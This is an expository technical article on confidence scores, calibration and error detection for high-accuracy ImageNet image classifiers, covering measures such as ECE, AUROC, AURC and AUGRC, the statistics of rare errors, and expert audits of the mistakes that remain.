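# Uncertainty quantification and error detection in high-accuracy image classifiers

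## Confidence scores, calibration and error detection

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". The best ones are neural networks, and on a list of a thousand labels they give the right answer about nine times in ten. Uncertainty quantification means giving each answer a number that tracks how likely it is to be correct. One use of that number is error detection, which means picking out the wrong answers without seeing the right ones.

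A confidence score is a number that comes with a prediction and should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be correct. Such scores are useful because a wrong label usually looks just like a right one. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives two examples of systems that need them. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about an obstacle, and an automated diagnosis system should pass doubtful cases to a doctor.

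Several research fields developed such scores in parallel. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, identify four that share the stated aim of catching a classifier's failures: misclassification detection, selective classification, predictive uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection, which looks for images unlike the training data. Each field has its own measures and baselines. Different measures can give different rankings of two classifiers' confidence scores, so a reported improvement is hard to interpret without knowing which measure the researchers used.

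### From image to probability

The network takes an image as a grid of pixel values and transforms it through many layers. The layer just before the output produces a vector $h$ of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called features. A final linear layer then computes one raw score per class, $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, using weights $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ that the network learned in training. These raw scores, called logits, can be any real numbers, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

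The softmax function turns the logits of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them sum to one. For three classes with logits 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities come out at 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The largest of them is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

$$\text{MSP} = \max_k \pi_k$$

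Here the MSP is 0.867. The MSP requires no extra computation, which partly explains why it became the standard confidence score. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, trace its use to 1995 work on neural classifiers.

The MSP is one of several possible confidence scores. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, list others that need only the logits, including the largest logit, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and the negative entropy, which is high when one class holds nearly all the probability. Other methods run the network several times, or run several networks, and combine the outputs. The score can also come from a separate model that does not affect the prediction.

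### ImageNet and its accuracy record

Most of the evidence about large classifiers comes from ImageNet-1k, the dataset of a 2012 image-recognition contest. It has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 categories (*Beyond MACs*, 2026). The usual metric is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class matches the label.

*MAPS* (2026), a study that probes vision networks with synthetic scenes, lists pretrained AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest, at 56.5% top-1 accuracy. It also lists ResNet-101 at 77.4% and DenseNet-161 at 77.1%, both from families in wide use by 2017, and the later ConvNeXt-Base at 84.1%. The highest accuracy on the leaderboard in Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026) is 91.0%, for CoCa. The top two entries on another leaderboard, Wizwand, are 90.94% and 90.88%. Leaderboards don't include every paper,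 so 91% is best read as the highest commonly reported figure. The gain of nearly 14 points over ResNet-101 compares an ordinary network of 2017 with the top model of 2026, so the record itself may have risen by less.

Networks trained only on ImageNet-1k remain about five points lower. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for its largest model, compared with 85.4% and 85.5% for the best earlier comparable networks. *StableTTA* (2026) reports a much higher 96.0% for ConvNeXt-Large, using a method that adapts a trained model at test time. The same method raises AlexNet from 56.5% to 89.3%, a gain so large that the test protocol needs an independent check before the result can be compared with ordinary accuracies.

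A classifier with 91% accuracy still mislabels about 4,500 of the 50,000 validation images, compared with about 11,300 for ResNet-101. Studies of confidence scores mostly use classifiers with accuracies between 80% and 90%, so any claim about much more accurate ones is an extrapolation.

### Calibration: the number is right on average

There are two separate things to want from a confidence score. One is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Guo and colleagues put it this way: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

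$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

No finite test set can settle this for every value of $p$, because hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The usual workaround is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bands of equal width by confidence (15 is a common choice), takes the gap between mean accuracy and mean confidence in each band $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to how many predictions each band holds:

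$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

When a network's confidence runs too high or too low across the board, the standard correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues made popular, though Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, find the idea already in a statistical test from 1958. The trained network stays as it is. One runs it on labelled images that it did not see in training, the calibration set, and keeps the logits. One then divides all the logits by a single positive number $T$, the temperature, and looks for the $T$ that minimises the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability on the true label:

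$$\mathcal{L}(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \text{softmax}(z_i / T)_{y_i}$$

Once the temperature $T$ is fixed, the logits of every new image are divided by it. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. For example, with $T = 2$ the logits 5, 3 and 1 become 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) drops from 0.867 to 0.665.

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number, which leaves the largest logit the largest, so the predictions and accuracy do not change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only correction linear in the logits that always preserves predictions. More flexible variants such as matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix, can alter predictions and are harder to fit on a small calibration set. Temperature scaling can still change which of two images has the higher maximum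 softmax probability (MSP), and researchers disagree about how much that helps error detection.

$T$ is easy to fit because the loss is convex in $1/T$ and has a single minimum, provided that the calibration set contains at least one wrong prediction. Without any errors, the loss keeps falling as $T$ goes to zero, and the classifier's confidence in every prediction approaches 1. Mattei and Loureiro think this usually means the calibration set was too small, and they suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding light regularisation. The problem is unlikely on ImageNet, where even a classifier with 91% accuracy makes about ninety errors per thousand images.

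*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) proposes choosing the temperature $T$ so that mean confidence on the calibration set equals accuracy there, instead of minimizing cross-entropy.

### Ranking: wrong predictions score lower

Wrong predictions should also get lower confidence scores than correct ones, which calibration does not guarantee. Galil and colleagues illustrate the difference with two hypothetical stock-market classifiers. Model A is right 95% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every prediction. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its scores cannot be used to find the errors because they are all the same. Model B is right only 40% of the time, and its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.4, which is poor, but an investor who ignores every prediction with a confidence below 0.5 never acts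 on a wrong one.

A ranking needs no probabilities, so any real number will do as a score. Its natural use is selective classification: accept a prediction if its score $g(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise decline to answer. Two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of images accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among those:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau], \qquad \text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}$$

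where $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. A lower threshold buys coverage, normally at the price of more risk.

### Ten predictions, two of them wrong

Suppose a classifier labels ten images and gets eight right. The table sorts the predictions from most to least confident, and each row uses a threshold just low enough to accept one more prediction than the row above. The last column shows what the selective risk would be if the two errors had the two lowest scores.

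| Rank | Confidence | Outcome | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | wrong | 30% | 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.96 | right | 40% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.94 | right | 50% | 0.200 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.92 | right | 60% | 0.167 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.90 | right | 70% | 0.143 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.86 | right | 80% | 0.125 | 0 |
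| 9 | 0.78 | right | 90% | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.62 | wrong | 100% | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The third-ranked prediction is a confident error, meaning a wrong prediction with a score as high as that of most correct ones. A user who can tolerate no mistakes can therefore accept only the first two predictions, but could accept eight with a perfect ranking.

With five confidence bands of width 0.2, eight of the ten predictions fall between 0.8 and 1. Their mean confidence is 0.94 and their accuracy is 0.875, a gap of 0.065. The other two have a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.50, a gap of 0.20. Weighting each gap by its share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.8 × 0.065 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.092.

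AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random correct prediction has a higher score than a random wrong one. For example, a classifier might make ten predictions, of which the ones with the third-highest and lowest scores are wrong. The eight correct and two wrong predictions form 16 pairs. The lowest-scoring error ranks below all eight correct predictions, so 8 pairs are in the right order. The other error ranks below only two correct predictions, which adds 2 more. The AUROC is therefore 10/16, or 0.625, where a useless score would give 0.5 and a perfect one 1. With so few errors, the AUROC depends heavily on where each one ranks.

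AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, condenses the selective-risk column into one number, and lower is better. In the form that Zhou and colleagues analyse, it is the mean of the column, here 0.153. The perfect ranking has a mean of 0.031, which is above zero because full coverage includes the two errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the ideal curve for a classifier of accuracy $a$. Its selective risk is 0 up to a coverage of $a$, and $1 - a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The area between the real curve and the ideal one is the excess AURC, or E-AURC, which in the example is 0.153 − 0.031 = 0.122.

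AURC can change when AUROC does not. If the two errors in the example move from places 3 and 10 to places 6 and 7, the number of correctly ordered pairs is still 10, so AUROC stays at 0.625, but AURC falls from 0.153 to 0.112. An error near the top adds more to AURC because it first counts in an error rate computed over few predictions, and it then counts in the rate for every later row. By the formula of Zhou and colleagues, an error in third place here has about 14 times the weight of one in last place.

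Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this a defect, and they propose to divide by all predictions instead of only the accepted ones:

$$\text{generalised risk}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]$$

This is the probability that a prediction is both accepted and wrong. The area under its curve is the AUGRC, and it has a simple relation to AUROC and accuracy:

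$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

For the ten predictions, that gives 0.375 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.08. Averaged over all thresholds, 8% of predictions would be undetected errors. A perfect ranking would reduce this to 0.02. With the errors in places 6 and 7, it remains 0.08, and AUROC is also unchanged.

The difference matters on real data too. Traub and colleagues compared two confidence scores on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. One came from a classifier with about 95.5% accuracy, which was more accurate than the other and better at ranking its errors. It still had the worse AURC because of a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Across six datasets and 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

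### Comparing classifiers of different accuracy

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed classifier. Differences in accuracy make it harder to compare the confidence scores of two classifiers, because some of these measures depend on both accuracy and the quality of the confidence score.

| Measure | Ten predictions | Same predictions, perfect ranking | Role of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.092 | depends on the scores | no direct role |
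| AUROC | 0.625 | 1 | no direct role, but accuracy decides which errors there are to rank |
| AURC | 0.153 | 0.031 | strong |
| E-AURC | 0.122 | 0 | weaker, still present |
| AUGRC | 0.080 | 0.020 | deliberate, by the formula above |

Galil and colleagues show that accuracy influences both AURC and E-AURC by comparing two classifiers with constant confidence scores, which cannot rank predictions. One classifier has 20% accuracy and the other 80%, and their AURCs are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as their error rates. E-AURC subtracts the ideal curve to remove this influence, but the values are 0.318 and 0.178, so the more accurate classifier still does much better. A lower E-AURC for a newer, more accurate network therefore does not by itself show that the network's confidence score improved.

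Both of these classifiers have an AUROC of 0.5, as they should. But AUROC has its own weakness, which is that it can rise when a classifier gets worse. Ding and colleagues showed this in 2019 with an artificial construction that also works on the ten predictions. If the least confident correct prediction becomes wrong but keeps its score of 0.78, accuracy drops from 80% to 70%. The errors now rank 3rd, 9th and 10th in confidence, and 16 of the 21 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC rises from 0.625 to 0.762. AUGRC, where lower is better, worsens from 0.080 to 0.095.

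Researchers disagree about how often this happens outside constructed examples. Jaeger and colleagues worry about it because many methods for improving confidence scores change how the classifier is trained, and a method that reduces accuracy may add errors that are easy to detect. Galil and colleagues reply that a real network is unlikely to keep the same confidence when its prediction changes, and that they saw no such effect among the 523 ImageNet classifiers they tested. They add that a classifier with a higher AUROC is better at separating its errors from its correct predictions, even if it makes more errors. Both points seem right, and AUROC is still usable as a measure of ranking as long as accuracy is reported with it.

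The recommendations have changed accordingly. In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure, arguing that users care about undetected errors, not about whether better classification or better detection prevented them. In 2024, a team that again included Jaeger kept this argument but replaced AURC with AUGRC to remove the heavy weight on confident errors. The choice matters less when comparing two scores on the same classifier, since the accuracy is identical and only the ranking can differ.

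If an application requires a fixed accuracy, such as 95%, one can compare classifiers by the largest coverage at which their accepted predictions reach it, instead of by averages. This measure can reverse a ranking by accuracy. In the comparison by Galil and colleagues, EfficientNet-V2-XL has higher ImageNet accuracy and a better AURC than a smaller network, ViT-B/32-SAM. But too many of its errors are among its most confident predictions, so its selective accuracy does not exceed 95% at any coverage, while the smaller network's does at every coverage below one half.

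## What changes when errors become rare

As a classifier gets more accurate, its errors can become harder to flag in three ways. A larger share of alarms is false, because more correct predictions can set off false alarms and fewer wrong ones can set off real alarms. There are fewer errors to learn from and measure with. The remaining errors may also differ in kind from those that disappeared. For example, Shin and Kim (2026) argue in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that deployed systems accept confident predictions automatically, so confident errors pass unnoticed, and that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) has a structural blind spot.

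The rise in false alarms and most of the measurement problem follow from arithmetic. Experiments are needed to determine what kinds of error remain and whether a few hundred of them are enough to train a detector.

### More false alarms from the same detector

Suppose a detector flags 80% of a classifier's wrong predictions and 10% of its correct ones. The table shows what happens on 50,000 images, the size of the ImageNet validation set, at four error rates. The last column gives the false-alarm rate at which half the alarms would be real, if the detector still caught 80% of the errors.

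| Error rate | Errors | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | False-alarm rate for half to be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 67% | 20% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,500 | 47% | 8.9% |
| 1% | 500 | 400 | 4,950 | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 40 | 4,995 | 0.8% | 0.08% |

The best ImageNet classifiers are about 91% accurate, so they are close to the second row. The last two rows are extrapolations for ImageNet, although classifiers for easier datasets already have error rates near 1%.

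With $t$ the share of errors that the detector flags, $f$ the share of correct predictions that it flags, and $\varepsilon$ the error rate, the share of real alarms is

$$\frac{t\,\varepsilon}{t\,\varepsilon + f\,(1-\varepsilon)}, \qquad \text{or, as odds,} \qquad \frac{\text{real alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{t}{f}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Here $t/f$ is 8, so an alarm always multiplies the odds of an error by 8. At an error rate of 20% the odds go from 1:4 to 2:1. At 0.1% they go from 1:999 to 8:999, which is still less than one in a hundred.

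The ranking is equally good in all four rows because AUROC does not depend on how many predictions are correct or wrong. If the scores of correct and wrong predictions follow normal distributions of equal width, a detector with these rates has an AUROC of about 0.93.

That is better than the MSP usually does on ImageNet. Across the 523 classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, its AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, a score with an AUROC of 0.85 would flag about 27% of correct predictions at the threshold that catches 80% of the errors. If the classifier's error rate were 10%, only about a quarter of the flagged predictions would be errors.

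Under the normal model, a detector that catches 80% of errors, with half of its alarms being real errors, needs an AUROC of about 0.94 at an error rate of 10%, 0.99 at 1%, and 0.998 at 0.1%. Real scores may not follow normal distributions, so these values only indicate roughly how much the ranking must improve as errors become rarer.

The same problem occurs in other fields that predict rare events. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violent reoffending, considers a tool with an AUROC of 0.70. About 70% of its "high-risk" flags are correct if half the population reoffends, about 25% if a tenth does, and about 10% if 3% does. These figures are rough. If the tool's detection and false-alarm rates stayed fixed as reoffending became rarer, about 21% and 7% of flags would be correct in the last two cases.

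AUROC does not depend on the error rate, which makes it useful for comparing scores. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) ranked six models on 156 datasets that differed in how common the positive class was, and the models' ranks varied least under AUROC. But for the same reason, a user who knows the AUROC and not the error rate cannot work out how many alarms will be real.

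The table is based on the assumption that a classifier's ranking stays equally good as its accuracy improves. This is a reasonable starting point for ImageNet, where Galil and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.03 between accuracy and AUROC. Results from Jaeger and colleagues on CIFAR-10 allow a check at higher accuracy. Their convolutional network had 94.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.937, and their vision transformer had 98.8% and 0.949. Although the transformer ranked its errors at least as well, only about 12% of its alarms would be actual errors at a threshold that catches 80% of errors, compared with about 34% for the convolutional network, again assuming normal distributions.

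How much this matters depends on what happens to flagged images. If a person checks each one, the number of checks per error found rises from about two at an error rate of 10% to 13 at 1% and 126 at 0.1%. If the system instead declines to answer, the detector still lowers the error rate among accepted images about as well as before, from 1% to 0.22% for example. But the system then declines about a tenth of all images, nearly all of which it had classified correctly.

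False alarms also affect average precision, a common measure of error detection. It summarises the share of flagged cases that are truly positive over all thresholds, and its value depends on which class counts as positive. For a classifier with 99% accuracy, a useless score has an average precision of about 0.99 if correct predictions are the positive class and about 0.01 if errors are. Jaeger and colleagues point out that average precision with errors as the positive class is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier makes many errors. Neither version is suitable for comparing classifiers of different accuracy.

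### Measuring a ranking with few errors

An AUROC computed on a test set is an estimate, and its precision depends mostly on the number of errors in the set. The standard formula comes from radiology. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, wanted to know how many scans of diseased and healthy patients a study needs. With wrong predictions in place of diseased patients and correct predictions in place of healthy ones, the standard error of an AUROC of $\theta$ is

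$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_e - 1)(Q_1 - \theta^2) + (n_c - 1)(Q_2 - \theta^2)}{n_e\, n_c}}$$

where $n_e$ is the number of errors and $n_c$ the number of correct predictions. $Q_1$ is the probability that two random errors both have lower confidence than a random correct prediction. $Q_2$ is the probability that one random error has lower confidence than two random correct predictions. Hanley and McNeil approximate them from the AUROC alone:

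$$Q_1 = \frac{\theta}{2-\theta}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}.$$

For an AUROC of 0.85, $Q_1$ is 0.739 and $Q_2$ is 0.781. With 500 errors among 50,000 images, the three terms of the numerator are about 0.13, 8.3 and 2,900. Dividing their sum by 500 × 49,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.011.

| Error rate | Errors in 50,000 images | Standard error | 95% range around 0.85 |
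|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 0.0035 | 0.843 to 0.857 |
| 1% | 500 | 0.011 | 0.829 to 0.871 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.034 | 0.783 to 0.917 |

The range in the last row covers most of the spread that Galil and colleagues found across 523 classifiers. Fifty errors are too few to reliably distinguish a typical ImageNet classifier from one of the worst.

When errors are rare, the third term dominates the numerator and $n_c$ nearly cancels, so the standard error is about $0.24/\sqrt{n_e}$. More correct predictions would hardly reduce it, and halving it takes four times as many errors. For a classifier with 99.9% accuracy, a standard error of 0.0035 would take about five million labelled images.

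The exact values depend on how the scores are distributed. The approximations for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ assume exponential distributions. With 50 errors, two normal distributions of equal width would give about 0.027 instead of 0.034. The range also becomes asymmetric when the AUROC is close to 1 and there are few errors, so Hanley and McNeil recommend exact, asymmetric intervals in that case.

In the CIFAR-10 comparison above, the vision transformer with 98.8% accuracy makes only about 124 errors on the 10,000 test images. With so few errors, its AUROC of 0.949 has a standard error of about 0.014 for a single run, which is larger than its 0.012 lead over the convolutional network. The data are compatible with the transformer's ranking being slightly better than the convolutional network's, equal to it or slightly worse.

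Comparing two scores requires even more errors. Hanley and McNeil calculated that a study needs 350 errors and 350 correct predictions per score to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.90. Unlimited correct predictions would reduce the number of errors needed by only about a fifth. At an error rate of 0.1%, finding 350 errors takes 350,000 labelled images.

These numbers assume a separate set of cases for each score. Most studies of confidence scores instead apply several scores to the same predictions, which makes the comparison more precise. An image that is difficult for one score is often difficult for another, so their AUROCs rise and fall together from one sample to the next. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) uses this correlation to reduce the standard error of the difference. With 50 errors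 and a standard error of 0.034 for each AUROC, the difference has a standard error of 0.048 if the two AUROCs are independent, but 0.015 if their correlation is 0.9. The reduction is smaller when comparing two different classifiers, because they make different errors even on the same images.

High accuracy can also distort an AUROC through rounding. Accurate networks often assign probabilities so close to 1 that a computer stores them as exactly 1, which erases the differences between those predictions. Jaeger and colleagues found that this happened to 82% of their CIFAR-10 vision transformer's predictions at the usual 32-bit precision. The AUROC of its MSP was 0.859, but 0.949 at 64-bit precision. On BREEDS, a dataset built from ImageNet images, rounding reduced AUROC from 0.944 to 0.889 for a classifier with 97.9% accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing the softmax at 64-bit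 precision or dividing the logits by a temperature first. Without either step, a study may report that an accurate classifier ranks its errors badly even though its logits rank them well.

### What ECE misses

Although expected calibration error (ECE) uses every prediction, it does not get around the shortage of errors, because it does not measure ranking. The stock-market classifier that always reports a confidence of 0.95 has an ECE of zero but cannot flag any errors.

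When errors are rare, a low expected calibration error (ECE) is almost automatic. A model with 99% accuracy that reports a confidence of 1.0 for every prediction, including its errors, has an ECE of only 0.01. At 99.9% accuracy, its ECE would be 0.001. More generally, if a classifier is overconfident in every confidence band, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Mean confidence cannot exceed 1, so the ECE cannot exceed the error rate. A fall in ECE from 0.05 to 0.005 may therefore reflect only better accuracy.

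A classifier can even have an ECE of zero when its more confident predictions are wrong more often. Suppose it assigns a confidence of 0.95 to half its predictions, of which 99% are right, and 0.99 to the other half, of which 95% are right. With the usual 15 bands, both groups fall into the top band, which runs from 0.933 to 1. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.97, so the ECE is zero, but the AUROC is about 0.33, which is worse than a random score.

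A low ECE is also easy to produce on purpose. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating groups of networks, notes that replacing the top probability of every prediction with the model's average accuracy lowers ECE, but the confidence score then no longer distinguishes one image from another. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) tested a method of this kind with a pretrained vision transformer on ImageNet, using 10,000 validation images to estimate accuracy and the other 40,000 for testing. It kept the predicted classes separate from the confidence so that test accuracy did not change. A reader who sees only accuracy and calibration error cannot tell this method from a useful one.

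Conversely, a classifier can be poorly calibrated and still rank its errors well. *ShiftGuard* (2026) studied an overconfident classifier of everyday objects and animals, which had a mean MSP of 0.981 but an accuracy of 92.4% on a set of 1,000 images. On the test set, its ECE was 0.049, but its MSP ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.923.

Some measures respond to both properties, including cross-entropy (the loss that temperature scaling minimises) and the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth). Both get worse if a method replaces informative confidences with a constant. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that both correlate strongly with the error rate, and it subtracted the part that accuracy explains before comparing models. Without such a correction, both measures have the same weakness as AURC when classifiers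 differ in accuracy.

### Bias in the estimate of ECE

ECE is hard to estimate for accurate classifiers, even as a measure of calibration. Two biases work in opposite directions. Grouping predictions into bands can make ECE too low, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same band cancel, as in the upside-down example. Chance variation pushes ECE up, because even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy in a band rarely matches its mean confidence exactly, and ECE counts every gap as positive.

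Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured the combined effect by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). They fitted smooth curves to the confidence scores and accuracies of ten real networks so they could calculate the true calibration error. They then drew many artificial test sets from those curves and compared the average ECE with the true value. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, so the estimate becomes less reliable as calibration improves.

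High accuracy adds to the problem because it pushes confidence scores towards 1. The scores were most skewed for the networks trained on CIFAR-10, which were the most accurate, and least skewed for those trained on ImageNet. When skewed scores are grouped into bands of equal width, most predictions fall into the top band, and the lower bands hold too few for a reliable estimate. Estimates from bands with equal numbers of predictions were less biased on all three datasets, although the advantage was smaller on ImageNet.

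The number of bands also matters, and Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number grows with the size of the test set. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) later derived upper bounds on the bias, and the number of bands that minimises them, in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*. Roelofs and colleagues propose increasing the number of equal-sized bands as long as accuracy never falls from one band to the next higher one. For the ten networks, this estimate picked the best of three recalibration methods seven times, while ordinary ECE did so three times. For models already close to perfect calibration, an older estimator that subtracts the expected effect of chance had less bias.

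Better estimators still need a lot of data. In a further simulation, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 predictions to reliably detect a calibration error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. They spread the confidence scores evenly between 0 and 1, so these numbers do not apply directly to a classifier with 99% accuracy. But an overconfident classifier with 99.9% accuracy has an ECE of at most 0.001 and makes about one error on a test set of 1,000 images. One error more or less changes the measured accuracy by 0.001, which is as large as the largest possible ECE for this classifier.

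## Which errors remain on ImageNet

Many apparent errors of very accurate ImageNet classifiers are correct answers that the label contradicts, which makes it harder to measure how well a confidence score detects errors. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reports this from a manual review of images misclassified by two classifiers with top-1 accuracies of 89.5% and 90.9%. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) automated the review, applied it to 962 classifiers, and also found many such cases.

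### Several correct answers for one image

ImageNet gives each image one label, but many images show several things. Peychev and colleagues give the example of an image labeled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence. Top-1 accuracy counts the answer "barn" as an error. Multi-label accuracy counts any class on the image's list of valid answers as correct.

The lists of valid labels in both audits go back to 2020, when Shankar and colleagues had three experts review the predictions of about 70 models on 20,000 of the validation images. Roughly a fifth of the images had more than one valid label. When any valid label counts as correct, the leading classifiers score above 95%. For example, the weaker of the two classifiers in the expert audit has a top-1 accuracy of 89.5% but a multi-label accuracy of 96.3%.

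These lists contain only the original labels and answers that earlier models gave. If a new model is the first to name an object, its answer counts as wrong until someone reviews it. The title of the expert audit refers to such a case, an image labelled "dough" in which the model recognised an unbaked bagel.

### An expert review of every mistake

The 89.5% classifier is ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion parameters. It made 676 apparent mistakes on the 20,000 images, and for 221 of them no earlier model had given the same answer. Five reviewers examined all 221. Their review tool showed the image, the predicted class, its softmax score, and the answers that earlier reviewers had accepted or rejected. The reviewers looked at a class's other validation images to decide what the class covered, and sometimes searched the web. In one case they identified a city by a bridge in the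 background, then confirmed that a yellow car was one of that city's taxis.

The reviewers discussed every image on which they disagreed and then took a majority vote. In 140 of the 221 cases they found that the prediction was correct or the label was wrong. They then went through the other 536 mistakes to sort them by type, and struck out another 158. In total, about 44% of the apparent mistakes were correct, unclear or due to a bad label, and 378 remained. (The exact counts differ by a few images within the paper.)

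The reviewers sorted the remaining mistakes into four categories:

- **Fine-grained:** the model confuses two similar classes, such as two breeds of large white dog.
- **Fine-grained, out of vocabulary:** the image shows something that is not among the thousand classes, and the model names a similar class. It called a chinchilla a hamster, for instance.
- **Spurious correlation:** the model names something that the surroundings suggest but that is not there, such as a desktop computer in a picture of a desk, a monitor and a mouse.
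- **Non-prototypical:** the object is an unusual example of its class, such as a stove that looks like a hamper.

They also rated each mistake as major or minor. A major mistake, such as labeling pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle", is one that would look obviously wrong to a person who knows the class definitions.

The second classifier, Greedy Soups, averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks. The reviewers checked its 198 new answers in the same way and found that 92 were correct or had a problematic label.

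| | ViT-3B | Greedy Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Mistakes left after review | 378 | 249 |
| Multi-label accuracy after review | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| Fine-grained | 64.0% | 69.1% |
| Fine-grained, out of vocabulary | 14.3% | 10.4% |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| Non-prototypical | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Major | 40.7% | 35.7% |

The more accurate classifier has a smaller share of major mistakes, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.20). The mix of categories does not differ significantly either.

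Vasudevan and colleagues also released ImageNet-M, a set of 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made a major mistake. CoCa, which has 91.0% top-1 accuracy, classifies 42 of them correctly. Most older networks, from AlexNet to the ResNets, classify between 10 and 25 correctly, while ViT-3B gets none right because the set contains only images it misclassified. The set is too small to tell similar models apart, and Vasudevan and colleagues recommend using it mainly to inspect individual mistakes.

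### Sorting the errors of 962 classifiers

Expert review is too slow for hundreds of models, so Peychev and colleagues wrote a program that assigns each top-1 error to the first of these explanations that fits:

1. **Overlapping classes.** The predicted class includes the labelled one. "Tusker" is an acceptable answer for an African elephant.
2. **Missing labels.** The predicted class is on the multi-label list. Errors that pass this step are multi-label errors.
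3. **Fine-grained.** The predicted class and a correct one belong to the same group of easily confused classes. The researchers defined 161 such groups by hand.
4. **Fine-grained, out of vocabulary.** The program finds the ten most similar training images and checks whether any has a label from the same group as the prediction. If so, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, chooses among related names from the WordNet dictionary. The explanation fits if the best name is not an ImageNet class.
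5. **Non-prototypical.** The image is one that the expert panel marked as unusual.
6. **Spurious correlation.** The predicted class and a correct one are among 1,019 pairs of classes that repeatedly appear together in other images.

Any error the program leaves unexplained counts as a severe model failure. It left 62 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes unexplained, and its category matched the panel's for 73% of the others.

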